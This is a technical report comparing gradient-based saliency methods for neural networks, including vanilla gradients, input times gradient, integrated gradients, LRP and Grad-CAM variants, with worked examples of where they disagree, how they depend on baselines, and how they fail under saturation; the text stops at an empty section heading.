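# Choosing a gradient saliency method: vanilla gradients, activation times gradient, and whether the choice changes conclusions

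## What do gradient saliency methods compute?

Gradient saliency methods estimate how much each part of an input, or each internal component of a neural network, matters to one of the network's outputs. They might assign a score to every pixel of a photograph that a network classifies as a gazelle, or to every word of a film review. Researchers display these scores as a heatmap or rank them to infer what the network relies on. All of these methods start from the derivative of the output with respect to each input value or internal activation, which is quick to compute. The simplest method uses the derivative unchanged, while a common alternative multiplies it by the corresponding input value or activation.

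Terminology varies. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of an online textbook on interpretable machine learning, lists sensitivity map, pixel attribution map, feature relevance and feature contribution among the names in use. This report uses "saliency method" and "attribution method" interchangeably.

### The gradient of one output

For present purposes a trained network is a fixed function. It takes an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), for instance the pixel intensities of an image, and returns several numbers: one per class in a classifier, or one per possible next token (a word or word fragment) in a language model. A saliency method needs a single number to differentiate, the target output f(x). Often this is a logit, the raw score of a class before the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities. The vanilla gradient is the list of partial derivatives

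$$g_i(x) = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

If gᵢ is 3, then raising xᵢ by 0.001 with all other inputs fixed raises the output by about 0.003. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all n derivatives in one backward pass. Replacing xᵢ in the formula with a hidden neuron's activation gives the effect of a very small change in that activation.

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed this derivative as an explanation of single decisions by any classifier, and linked it to the older practice of sensitivity analysis in statistics. For a two-class model with probability p(x) for the positive class, their "explanation vector" is the gradient of p at the example being explained. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in that feature raises or lowers the predicted probability, and its absolute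 value shows how strongly. For classifiers that output only a label, such as k-nearest neighbours, they fitted a smooth approximation to the classifier's labels and differentiated that.

Baehrens and colleagues took their main test from drug discovery. A model predicted whether a chemical compound causes mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures. When they ranked the substructures by average gradient over 4,512 test compounds, nine of the ten known toxic ones came out near the top, and the five known to detoxify had a mean rank of 138. The gradients also reflected an exception for epoxides, which generally make a compound mutagenic but do not do so in steroids. For steroids, the epoxide gradients were just below zero. These results are encouraging, but they test the model and the method together, so wrong rankings could have come from either. The paper also notes a weakness of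 the method, which is that where the predicted probability peaks, the gradient is zero even for a feature that decides the class.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to large image classifiers, citing Baehrens and colleagues for a similar technique. They began with a linear score, S(I) = w·I + b, where the size of each weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is highly non-linear, but near a given image I₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the gradient at I₀. Although the network was trained only on class labels, its maps also helped locate objects. Combined with colour-based segmentation, they gave a 46.4% error in a 2013 localisation contest, against 29.9% for the winner.

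The two papers differentiate different things. Baehrens and colleagues took a probability, Simonyan and colleagues the unnormalised class score. With S for the logits and p for the probabilities, the gradient of a log-probability is

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla S_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla S_k,$$

so it includes the effect of a pixel on every competing class, while the gradient of the logit concerns class c alone. Other choices are in use. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) compares the top class score with the training loss as the target output. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes contrastive versions, which differentiate the difference between two outputs, say the scores of "has" and "have", to find what favoured one word over the other.

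### Variations on the gradient

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced the word "vanilla" to this literature in *SmoothGrad*, to distinguish the unmodified gradient from the several modified versions that existed by then.

**Input times gradient** multiplies each input value xᵢ by its derivative gᵢ. When applied to a hidden component, the method is called activation times gradient. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) interpret the product as a first-order estimate of how the output changes when the input is set to zero.

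**Integrated gradients** requires a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any feature, such as a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, defined the score as the difference between input and baseline, multiplied by the average gradient along the straight line between them:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

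The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness.

**SmoothGrad** averages the gradient over copies of the input with random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues observed that a pixel's derivative can change sharply between two images that look identical to a person, and they reasoned that a local average would be more meaningful than the gradient at one point. They suggest noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 noisy copies.

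**Guided backpropagation** changes how gradients pass backward through ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Ordinary backpropagation lets a gradient through only where the unit's input was positive. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) also discard every negative gradient that arrives from the layer above. They note that this produces "an imputed version" of the gradient rather than the true one.

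**Layer-wise relevance propagation** (LRP) starts with the output value and distributes it backward through the network, layer by layer. In the basic rule from *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach et al., 2015), each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron with relevance 6 received contributions of 4 and −1, the two inputs get 8 and −2, which still sum to 6. The paper defines LRP by such conservation constraints, not by a specific algorithm, so two studies that both report LRP may have used different rules.

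**Ablation** replaces one element with its baseline, runs the network again and records the change in the output, without using a gradient. Zeiler and Fergus did this with parts of an image in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). The result depends heavily on what counts as one element. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues covered an image with grey patches of several sizes, and only the larger patches produced a map that concentrated on the main subject.

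| Method | What it needs besides network and input | Cost for one target output |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | Nothing | 1 backward pass |
| Input times gradient | Nothing (zero is the implied baseline) | 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | A baseline and a number of steps | 20 to 300 backward passes; 100 to 1,000 for a translation model |
| SmoothGrad | A noise level and noise samples | About 50 backward passes |
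| Guided backpropagation | An altered backward rule at each ReLU | 1 altered backward pass |
| LRP | A redistribution rule for each type of layer | 1 altered backward pass |
| Ablation | A baseline | No backward passes; n + 1 forward passes for n elements |

The step counts for integrated gradients come from Sundararajan and colleagues, who advise checking that the scores add up to roughly the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, and taking more steps if they don't. Ablation is fast enough for a twenty-word sentence, but Ancona and colleagues note that methods that alter the input can take hours on a single image.

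A one-variable network from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how much these quantities can differ. Let f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the vanilla gradient and input times gradient are both 0. SmoothGrad stays close to 0, because with noise at 20% of the range from 0 to 2, fewer than one sample in a hundred lands on the slope. Integrated gradients with baseline 0 averages a slope of 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, giving 2 × ½ = 1. Ablation also gives f(2) − f(0) = 1. None of these values is a miscalculation, since the output is constant near x = 2 but is 1 higher there than at x = 0.

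### From a vector to one score

A pixel in a colour image has three values and therefore three derivatives. A language network represents each token by an embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred numbers, so the gradient for each token is a vector of the same length. To compare how much two tokens matter, a researcher has to reduce each token's gradient to a single number.

There are several ways to compute gradient saliency, each corresponding to a different small change in the embedding. For example, suppose word A has the two-dimensional embedding (0.5, 0.5) and gradient (0.6, −0.6), and word B has embedding (2, 1) and gradient (0.3, 0.1).

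| Reduction | Small change whose effect it measures | Word A | Word B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum of the gradient | The same amount added to every dimension | 0 | 0.4 |
| Largest absolute value | The most effective change to one dimension | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Sum of absolute values (L1 norm) | The most effective change when every dimension may move by a fixed amount | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Root of the sum of squares (L2 norm) | The most effective step of a fixed length in any direction | 0.85 | 0.32 |
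| Dot product of gradient and embedding | Stretching the embedding by a small fraction | 0 | 0.7 |

Word A is the more important word by three of the measures and scores zero on the other two, although the network, input and gradient are the same for all five. The L1 norm, L2 norm and largest absolute value are never negative, so they can't distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it. The signed sum keeps the sign, but it measures the effect of adding an equal amount to every dimension of an embedding, which is of little interest because individual dimensions rarely mean anything. The dot product is input times gradient, summed over the dimensions of the word's embedding.

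Papers that use the same method name often reduce the gradient vector to a single score per word in different ways. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) groups the mean, the L1 norm and the L2 norm under "Gradient" explanations, citing different earlier studies for each. It credits the L1 norm to a 2016 paper by Li and colleagues. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) credits Li and colleagues with the average absolute value, which ranks words the same way as the L1 norm. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, also cite Li and colleagues when introducing the gradient, but take the L2 norm. In *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020), the formula labelled "L2 norm" has no square root. This doesn't affect the ranking, but a word twice as sensitive gets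 four times the score.

Input times gradient can also yield different quantities, depending on how the products are aggregated. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* computes one product per embedding dimension, then takes either the mean or the L2 norm of the products. The mean is the dot product of the embedding and its gradient, divided by the number of dimensions. The L2 norm is a different quantity and discards the sign.

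In image studies, "the gradient method" also refers to at least three different computations. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels. Shrikumar and colleagues, comparing their own method with what they describe as a similar map, summed over the channels, and wrote that Simonyan and colleagues had used the two-norm. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss "gradients" as a method, citing both Baehrens and Simonyan, but the comparison images they show are the gradient multiplied by the picture. Poerner and colleagues are unusually explicit in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018). They separately evaluate eight gradient methods, which combine the L2 norm or dot product, the simple or integrated gradient, and the raw score or probability.

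Displaying a saliency map involves further choices. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs, but that the sign was informative for white digits on a black background. They also capped extreme values at about the 99th percentile, because a few outlying pixels can otherwise make the rest of the map almost black.

### Two meanings of "reference method"

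With this many options a study has to settle on something, and the phrase "reference method" covers two quite different roles.

*ABLE* (2026), which characterises language models by their attribution patterns, uses input times gradient in all its main experiments because the method takes a single forward and backward pass and is well suited to mathematical analysis. An appendix includes a method based on altering the input. These are good practical reasons for choosing input times gradient, but they don't show whether another method would have led to the same conclusions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) instead runs ablation and integrated gradients side by side, both with the padding token as baseline.

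Researchers also use gradient scores to judge other explanations. Bastings and Filippova describe a debate over attention weights, which determine how much information a model takes from each token. Researchers in that debate tested attention weights partly by measuring their correlation with gradient scores. A low correlation is evidence against attention weights as an explanation only if the gradient scores are right.

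An alternative is to judge every explanation by its faithfulness, the degree to which the scores reflect what the output depends on. One common test removes the highest-scoring features and measures the drop in the prediction, while another keeps only those features. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that such criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of criterion partly determines which explanation is judged better. Some criteria also favour a method by construction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of completeness, which integrated gradients satisfies by definition.

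A finding obtained with a saliency method may reflect the method rather than the model. For example, a study might report that a sentiment classifier relies on punctuation because commas receive high scores. Those scores depend on the classifier, but also on the target output, the baseline, how vectors are reduced to numbers, and the choice of method. A method swap tests how much the method contributes by repeating the analysis with another saliency method while keeping the model, data, target output and baseline fixed.

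## What does multiplying the gradient by the activation add?

Multiplying the gradient by the activation takes only one extra multiplication per element, but it changes what the score measures. The vanilla gradient measures the effect of a very small change in an activation, while activation times gradient estimates the effect of setting the activation to zero.

### A first-order estimate of removal

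Let a be the current value of one input element or hidden activation, and write f(a) for the target output as a function of that value alone, with everything else fixed. If f is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives

$$f(a) - f(0) = a\,f'(a) - \tfrac{1}{2}a^2 f''(c)$$

for some c between 0 and a. The left-hand side is the ablation score with a baseline of zero, and the first term on the right is activation times gradient. The last term is the error. It vanishes if the output is linear in a, and for a given curvature it grows with the square of the activation. For f(a) = a² at a = 3, the product is 3 × 6 = 18, while removal really lowers the output by 9.

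In a network of ReLU units, the slope is constant except at kinks, where a unit switches on or off and the slope jumps. The product is calculated as if the slope at the current value stayed the same all the way down to zero. It is exact if there is no kink in between, but can be badly wrong otherwise.

Ancona and colleagues wrote the main alternatives to activation times gradient in the same form, as a feature's value multiplied by a derivative. Ablation to zero uses the average derivative as that feature alone rises from zero. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline uses the average derivative as all the features rise together. Activation times gradient uses the derivative at the input, where both paths end. So the three methods can disagree only if the gradient changes somewhere between zero and the input. How much it changes for the components of real language models has to be measured,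 and the next section covers this.

### Sensitivity and contribution

For f = 4x₁ + x₂ at the input (0.5, 10), the output is 12. The gradient is (4, 1), so x₁ ranks first: adding 0.1 to x₁ raises the output by 0.4, while adding 0.1 to x₂ raises it by only 0.1. The product of gradient and activation is (2, 10), so x₂ ranks first because it supplies 10 of the 12. Both scores are exact because the function is linear. They disagree because the gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a change in each input, while the product measures how much each input contributes to the current output.

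Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with an investor whose capital in ten years will be 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, so the final capital is $115,000, of which the first contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000. These contributions are the products of the gradient and the amount invested, and they explain where the $115,000 came from. The gradient alone is larger for the second investment, and it is the right guide for deciding where to put the next dollar. Ancona and colleagues argue that people who ask for an explanation usually want the contribution. They see the gradient as suited to tasks such as building adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to change the output drastically.

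Bastings and Filippova make the same distinction for text. A model may be sensitive to the input at some position in a sentence, but whether the word there was important for the prediction also depends on that word's embedding. They use "sensitivity" for what the gradient measures and "saliency" for what input times gradient and integrated gradients measure. Because this report uses "saliency" for all of these methods, "contribution" is a safer word for the latter.

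The labels "local" and "global" have opposite meanings in different papers. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient local, because it concerns tiny changes around the input, and the product global, because it compares the input with a distant baseline. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) call the coefficients of a regression its global explanation, because they are the same for every example, and call coefficient times value the local explanation of one example.

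Multiplying also removes the dependence on units, though the product still depends on where zero lies. If x₂ is a length and we convert it from metres to centimetres, its value becomes 1,000 and its gradient falls to 0.01, but the product is still 10. A ranking by vanilla gradient, however, can change with the units. This hardly matters for pixels, which all share one scale, but it matters a great deal for a table that mixes ages, incomes and blood pressures. It can also matter for hidden activations, whose typical sizes may differ widely.

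### The hidden zero baseline

If we re-encode x₂ in the example as z = x₂ − 10, the function becomes 4x₁ + z + 10 and the input becomes (0.5, 0). The predictions and the gradient, (4, 1), stay the same, but the product is now (2, 0). The second feature's score drops from 10, five sixths of the output, to 0 because the 10 is now in the constant term, which gets no score.

Both calculations are correct. The first compares x₂ = 10 with x₂ = 0, and the second compares x₂ = 10 with itself. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, note that multiplying the gradient by the input implicitly uses an all-zeros input as the baseline. Stating the baseline removes the ambiguity. The score is then (a − a′)g, where a′ is the value that stands for absence. If absence means x₂ = 0, then a′ is −10 on the new scale, and the score is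 again (0 − (−10)) × 1 = 10.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, carried out this kind of re-encoding on a trained network. Their network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU units and classified MNIST digits, small pictures of white handwritten numerals on black, with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same pictures with values from −1 to 0. It had the same weights, and they changed only the first-layer biases, the constants that units add to their weighted inputs. For a shift m and a unit with weights w, the new bias was

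$$b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m,$$

which cancels the shift exactly. The two networks make identical predictions, and both are 98.3% accurate. Their vanilla gradient maps were identical too, as were their guided backpropagation maps. The input times gradient maps differed, and so did integrated gradients with a zero baseline. The reason is simple arithmetic. With the first encoding the black background is 0 and can't receive a score. With the second encoding the white strokes are 0, and the digit itself can't receive one.

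Integrated gradients passed the test when the baseline was a black image, because Kindermans and colleagues defined black as the lowest pixel value and recomputed it after the shift. They then made that version fail too by adding a chequered pattern to the images instead of a constant and changing the biases to match. The pattern appeared in the saliency map although it did not affect the prediction. SmoothGrad passed or failed according to the method it averaged.

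Kindermans and colleagues conclude that methods which fail this test are unreliable, because a saliency method should mirror the model's sensitivity to a transformation of its input. That seems too strong for methods with an explicit baseline. If we shift the baseline by the same pattern as the images, the difference a − a′ and the gradients along the path stay the same, so integrated gradients gives the same map. The failure comes from specifying the baseline by its numerical value instead of by what it depicts. The criticism has more force against plain input times gradient, whose implicit baseline is always zero, and in domains where nobody knows which value represents absence.

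There are many such domains. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a medical model that takes blood sugar as an input. A reading of 0 would be fatal, yet with a zero baseline, blood sugar gets an attribution score of 0 for a patient with that reading. Similarly, a black baseline can't highlight black pixels, even when they make up much of the object, as in a photograph of a killer whale. The article also covers several other baselines for integrated gradients, which have their own problems. For example, using a blurred copy of the image gives more weight to fine detail, because smooth areas barely change when blurred. The image furthest from the original in pixel values still contains a lot of information about the original, so it represents absence poorly.

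DNA models have another form of this problem. A common encoding represents each letter by four numbers, a 1 for the letter present and three 0s, so a zero baseline stands for a position with no letter, which never occurs. Suppose a unit's weights for A, C, G and T at some position are 5, 6, 5 and 5. Since exactly one letter is always present, subtracting the mean of 5.25 from all four weights and adding it to the bias leaves the output unchanged for every sequence. But the score for an A at that position drops from 5 to −0.25. Shrikumar and colleagues recommended this subtraction in 2016, and it makes sense because the score then compares A with the average letter. The vanilla gradient changes here too, so although a constant shift doesn't affect it, other changes to a model that preserve its output can.

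### When the scores add up to the output

In the first version of the example, the products summed to the output (2 + 10 = 12), but after the re-encoding they summed to 2. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show that in ReLU networks generally, the constant terms account for the difference between the output and the sum of the products.

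In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number k multiplies every value inside the network by k as well. No unit switches on or off, because no value changes sign. Hence f(kx) = k f(x), a property that mathematicians call homogeneity of degree one. Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives a case of Euler's theorem:

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = f(x).$$

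Such a network outputs 0 when its input is zero, so this is completeness with a zero baseline. Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, so a single score can differ from the effect of setting that input to zero. For example, f = 3 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) outputs 6 at (3, 1). The gradient there is (3, −3), so the products are 9 and −3, which sum to 6. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output from 6 to 9, which matches its score of −3. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 6, but its score is 9.

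The products can also fail to sum to the output even when each one matches the effect of ablating its input. For f = x₁x₂ at (2, 3), the output is 6 and each product is also 6. Setting either input to zero lowers the output by 6, so each product matches its ablation effect, but together they sum to 12. Euler's theorem explains the factor of two, because f is homogeneous of degree two (doubling both inputs quadruples the output). Integrated gradients from zero assigns 3 to each input, which sums to the output. Networks with gates or attention contain many multiplications of this kind.

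Layer normalisation, a common step in language models, is a more extreme case. It centres a vector of activations and rescales it to a standard size, so multiplying the vector by k doesn't change the output. The degree is therefore zero, and the products must sum to zero. If a model applies layer normalisation just before computing its logits, then activation times gradient, summed over the whole vector entering this step, is practically zero whether the logit is 2 or 20. Individual scores may still be informative, but one can't read them as shares of the output.

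Biases leave a remainder even in plain ReLU networks. Srinivas and Fleuret treat each bias as one more input and obtain

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}.$$

The second sum is the part of the output that input times gradient leaves unassigned, and it can be much larger in magnitude than the output. In an example from the 2017 paper by Shrikumar and colleagues, a single unit computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 10.01 its output is 0.01, but the product gives x a score of 10.01, with −10 left over for the bias. At x = 9.99 the scores for x and the bias are both 0. A change of 0.02 in x therefore changes its score by about 10, although removing x changes the output by at most 0.01 over this range.

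Some of the biases that matter aren't listed among a network's parameters. Batch normalisation, for example, subtracts a running average from each activation, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that such implicit biases are often much larger than the explicit ones. Smooth activation functions also leave a gap between a unit's output and its slope times its input. A sigmoid unit with input 4 has an output of 0.98, but its slope times its input is only 0.07.

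FullGrad gives scores to the biases as well as the inputs. For image networks, it turns each layer's bias terms into maps and adds them to the input map. The paper that introduced FullGrad also proves that a map with only one score per input can't always be both complete and constant, as the gradient is, within each region where the network is linear. This is because a linear function of n inputs has n weights and a constant, and n scores can't encode n + 1 numbers.

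Integrated gradients satisfies completeness but not constancy, and Srinivas and Fleuret find the results counter-intuitive. They consider a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ while both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ once both exceed 1. At (4, 4), integrated gradients from zero gives scores of 10 and 6. At (1.5, 1.5) it gives 2.5 and 3.5, which reverses the ranking, although the gradient is (3, 1) at both points. Whether this is a flaw depends on what one wants to know. The function rises faster with x₂ for the first two thirds of the path from zero to (1.5, 1.5), and a score for the whole path should reflect that.

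### When the product equals another method

Layer-wise relevance propagation looks quite different from a gradient, since it passes shares of the output backward from neuron to neuron. In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues proved that its basic rule nevertheless reduces to input times gradient in networks built from piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs. The argument is short. Consider a path from neuron i through neuron j to output neuron k, with activations a and connection weights w. Neuron j receives the fraction aⱼwⱼₖ/aₖ of k's relevance, which starts out as aₖ. Neuron i then receives the fraction aᵢwᵢⱼ/aⱼ of that. Multiplying these together gives

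$$\frac{a_i w_{ij}}{a_j}\cdot\frac{a_j w_{jk}}{a_k}\cdot a_k = a_i\,w_{ij}\,w_{jk},$$

which is the activation of neuron i times the derivative along the path. Summing over all paths gives activation times gradient.

The cancellation requires the denominators to include the biases, because otherwise they don't equal the activations. It also applies only to ε-LRP, a rule named after the small number ε that keeps the denominators away from zero. Other LRP rules, such as those that treat positive and negative contributions differently, may not agree with the product.

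For a unit with input z and output s(z), ε-LRP replaces the slope s′(z) in backpropagation with the ratio s(z)/z, and multiplies the result by the input at the end. For a ReLU, both the slope and the ratio are 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. For a sigmoid at z = 0.01, the slope is 0.25 but the ratio is about 50. Ancona and colleagues showed that such large ratios concentrate the scores on a few features, and that the ε-LRP maps for networks with sigmoid or softplus units were not meaningful.

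DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in both papers, runs the network on a reference input as well as the actual one, and replaces each slope with the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. Ancona and colleagues found that this closely approximates integrated gradients with much less computation, except in networks that multiply activations together, such as gated recurrent networks, where DeepLIFT also loses completeness.

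Integrated gradients reduces to the product of gradient and input when it uses a single step and a zero baseline. Researchers estimate its integral by averaging the gradient at m points between the baseline and the input. In Bastings and Filippova's formula, the last point is the input itself, so when m = 1 the gradient is computed only there. In a ReLU network without biases, extra steps make no difference, because scaling the input down towards zero doesn't change the gradient.

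| Network, with a zero baseline | Methods whose scores equal input times gradient |
|---|---|
| Linear | ε-LRP, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, ablation |
| Weighted sums and ReLUs, no biases | ε-LRP, DeepLIFT, integrated gradients |
| Weighted sums and ReLUs, with biases | ε-LRP |
| Any differentiable network | Integrated gradients with one step, taken at the input |

Because of these identities, a study of a ReLU network that reports the same findings under input times gradient and ε-LRP has run one method twice. Methods that differ in general can also agree on a particular model. All the methods that Ancona and colleagues tested were equivalent on a very shallow network for classifying film reviews, because the network treated each word's effect as nearly independent of the others. They proved that the scores of any group of features in a linear model add up to the effect of removing that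 group, and that none of these methods has this property for groups of every size in a non-linear model.

### Multiplying does not cure saturation

A network saturates when its output stops responding to a feature that has already had its effect. Multiplying the gradient by the activation sometimes helps by including the sign and strength of the input, but it can't fix saturation. In the previous section, the product was 0 for f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, while ablation and integrated gradients gave 1. The Taylor estimate fails here because the product uses only the slope at x = 2, where the function is flat, and misses the kink at x = 1, between the input and zero. To rule out such cases, Sundararajan and colleagues require that if an input and its baseline differ in just one feature and lead to different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. FullGrad accounts for the missing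 1 but assigns it to the constant term, so x still gets a score of 0.

Ablation works in this example because there is only one feature. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) give a version with two inputs, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1). The output is 1, and ablating either input alone leaves it at 1, so both get a score of 0. Activation times gradient is also 0 for both. Ablating both inputs lowers the output to 0, and integrated gradients and DeepLIFT split that change equally, giving each input ½.

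Ancona and colleagues found something similar in a trained network with sigmoid units. They removed pixels from an MNIST image of a zero, starting with the highest-scoring ones. At first, removing the pixels with the highest ablation scores had the larger effect. After about 20 removals, removing those with the highest integrated gradients scores did, and many of those pixels were in the empty middle of the digit. Ancona and colleagues suggest that no single background pixel there matters much but that together they do. So when features are redundant, the product of gradient and activation and the single-feature ablation effect can both be zero even though the features matter together.

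Saturation may be common at the inputs that people want explained. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots the output of Inception V4, a large image classifier, as a black image gradually turns into a photograph. The score for the correct class rises early and is nearly flat close to the full photograph, so most of the large gradients occur in very dark versions of the picture. The paper shows this for only a handful of images, but it is what one would expect from a classifier that is confident about clear photographs.

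In a 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contained both the GATA and CAGATG patterns. On one sequence that the network classified correctly, input times gradient missed GATA, while DeepLIFT gave both patterns large scores. The researchers were promoting DeepLIFT and showed only one sequence, so the example shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

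Some saturation comes from the choice of target output and is easy to avoid. If a two-class model has a logit of 10, its probability is 0.99995 and the slope of the sigmoid is about 0.00005. Every gradient of the probability includes that factor, so every product of activation and gradient is tiny, even for features that determined the class. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend computing scores for the value before the final sigmoid or softmax. This avoids saturation at the last step but not inside the network.

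### Pooled and element-wise products in image networks

The most widely used products of activation and gradient in image work are the heatmaps of the Grad-CAM family. A convolutional network contains layers whose output is a stack of grids, or feature maps, each of which records where in the image some learned pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient over all positions of a feature map, multiply the whole map by this one number and add up the maps. With A for the activations, g for their gradients, k for the feature map and p for the position, the score at position p is

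$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \bar g_k\, A_{k,p}\Big), \qquad \bar g_k = \text{average of } g_{k,p} \text{ over all } p.$$

The final ReLU discards negative scores because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to keep only the regions that count as evidence for the class. Without it, the maps located objects less accurately. For the networks they used, the map is a 14 × 14 grid, which they enlarge to the size of the image.

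Draelos and Carin's HiResCAM omits the averaging and multiplies each activation by its own gradient, so the score is the sum over k of gₖ,ₚAₖ,ₚ. This is ordinary activation times gradient, and applied to the input image it would be input times gradient. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues designed LayerCAM to produce finer maps from earlier layers, where the grids have more cells. It also works position by position, but it sets negative gradients to zero before multiplying, according to the formulas in *Reliable Visualization for Deep Speaker Recognition* (2022).

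Grad-CAM and the element-wise product of gradient and activation can give different results even for a single feature map with two positions. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) and the gradients are (2, −2). The average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM produces a blank map. The element-wise product is (2, 0), which correctly shows that the first position raises the class score by 2.

Averaging the gradients can also reverse the sign of a position's contribution, as *MetaCAM* (2023) points out. Suppose the activations at two positions are (1, 3) and the gradients are (4, −2). The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives (1, 3) and rates the second position three times as important as the first. But the second position's gradient is negative, so to first order that position lowers the class score by 3 × 2 = 6.

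| Method | What multiplies each activation | Activations (1, 0), gradients (2, −2) | Activations (1, 3), gradients (4, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient of the feature map | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Grad-CAM with positive gradients only | Average after setting negative gradients to zero | (1, 0) | (2, 6) |
| HiResCAM | Gradient at that position | (2, 0) | (4, 0) |
| LayerCAM | Gradient at that position, or zero if negative | (2, 0) | (4, 0) |

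All the maps in the table show negative scores as zero. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) reports that some implementations average only the positive gradients but still use the name Grad-CAM, so the second row shows that version. On the first example, one program labelled Grad-CAM would therefore give a blank map, while another with the same label would mark the correct position.

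HiResCAM and LayerCAM agree in the table but can differ when there are several feature maps. Suppose two maps both have activation 1 at some position, with gradients of 2 and −3. HiResCAM adds the products to get −1 and leaves the position blank. LayerCAM drops the −3 before adding and marks the position with a 2, although on balance the evidence there counts against the class. That may be acceptable for finding objects, which LayerCAM was designed to do, but it poorly reflects what the score depends on.

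The case for the element-wise product is strongest in networks where a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. In these networks, the class score is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. The gradient of the score with respect to each activation is that activation's weight, so the element-wise products are the terms the network adds up. Draelos and Carin describe this as a guarantee that HiResCAM highlights only locations the model used. The guarantee applies to cells of the last convolutional layer's grid, each of which may depend on a large part of the image, so it is weaker for individual pixels than this description implies.

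Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical heatmaps at the last convolutional layer of many popular networks. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, for example, average each feature map over all positions before the final layer, so every position in a map has the same gradient. In networks that end with several fully connected layers, the methods differ, neither has a guarantee, and the element-wise product is again only a first-order estimate.

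To compare HiResCAM with Grad-CAM, Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet and a DenseNet to end in one fully connected layer without averaging, and tested them on 1,449 photographs of everyday objects. They measured how far each heatmap was from the locations the model used. HiResCAM's distance was 0 for every class by construction, because those locations are defined by the same products HiResCAM uses. Grad-CAM's average distance was never 0, and in the ResNet it ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes.

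Grad-CAM's heatmaps nevertheless overlapped slightly more with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, averaging 31.8% against 29.1% for HiResCAM in the ResNet, and 29.4% against 28.9% in the DenseNet. Crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of heatmaps judged Grad-CAM's to be larger, rounder and more focused on the object for most classes. Draelos and Carin attribute this to Grad-CAM's averaging of the gradients, which spreads a feature map's weight over positions the model made little use of. If a network recognises trains partly by the tracks, a faithful heatmap should include the tracks, so it will overlap less with the train. In some chest CT scans, Grad-CAM appeared to show that a network had detected a lung abnormality from the heart or the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

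## How well does activation times gradient predict the effect of changing a hidden component?

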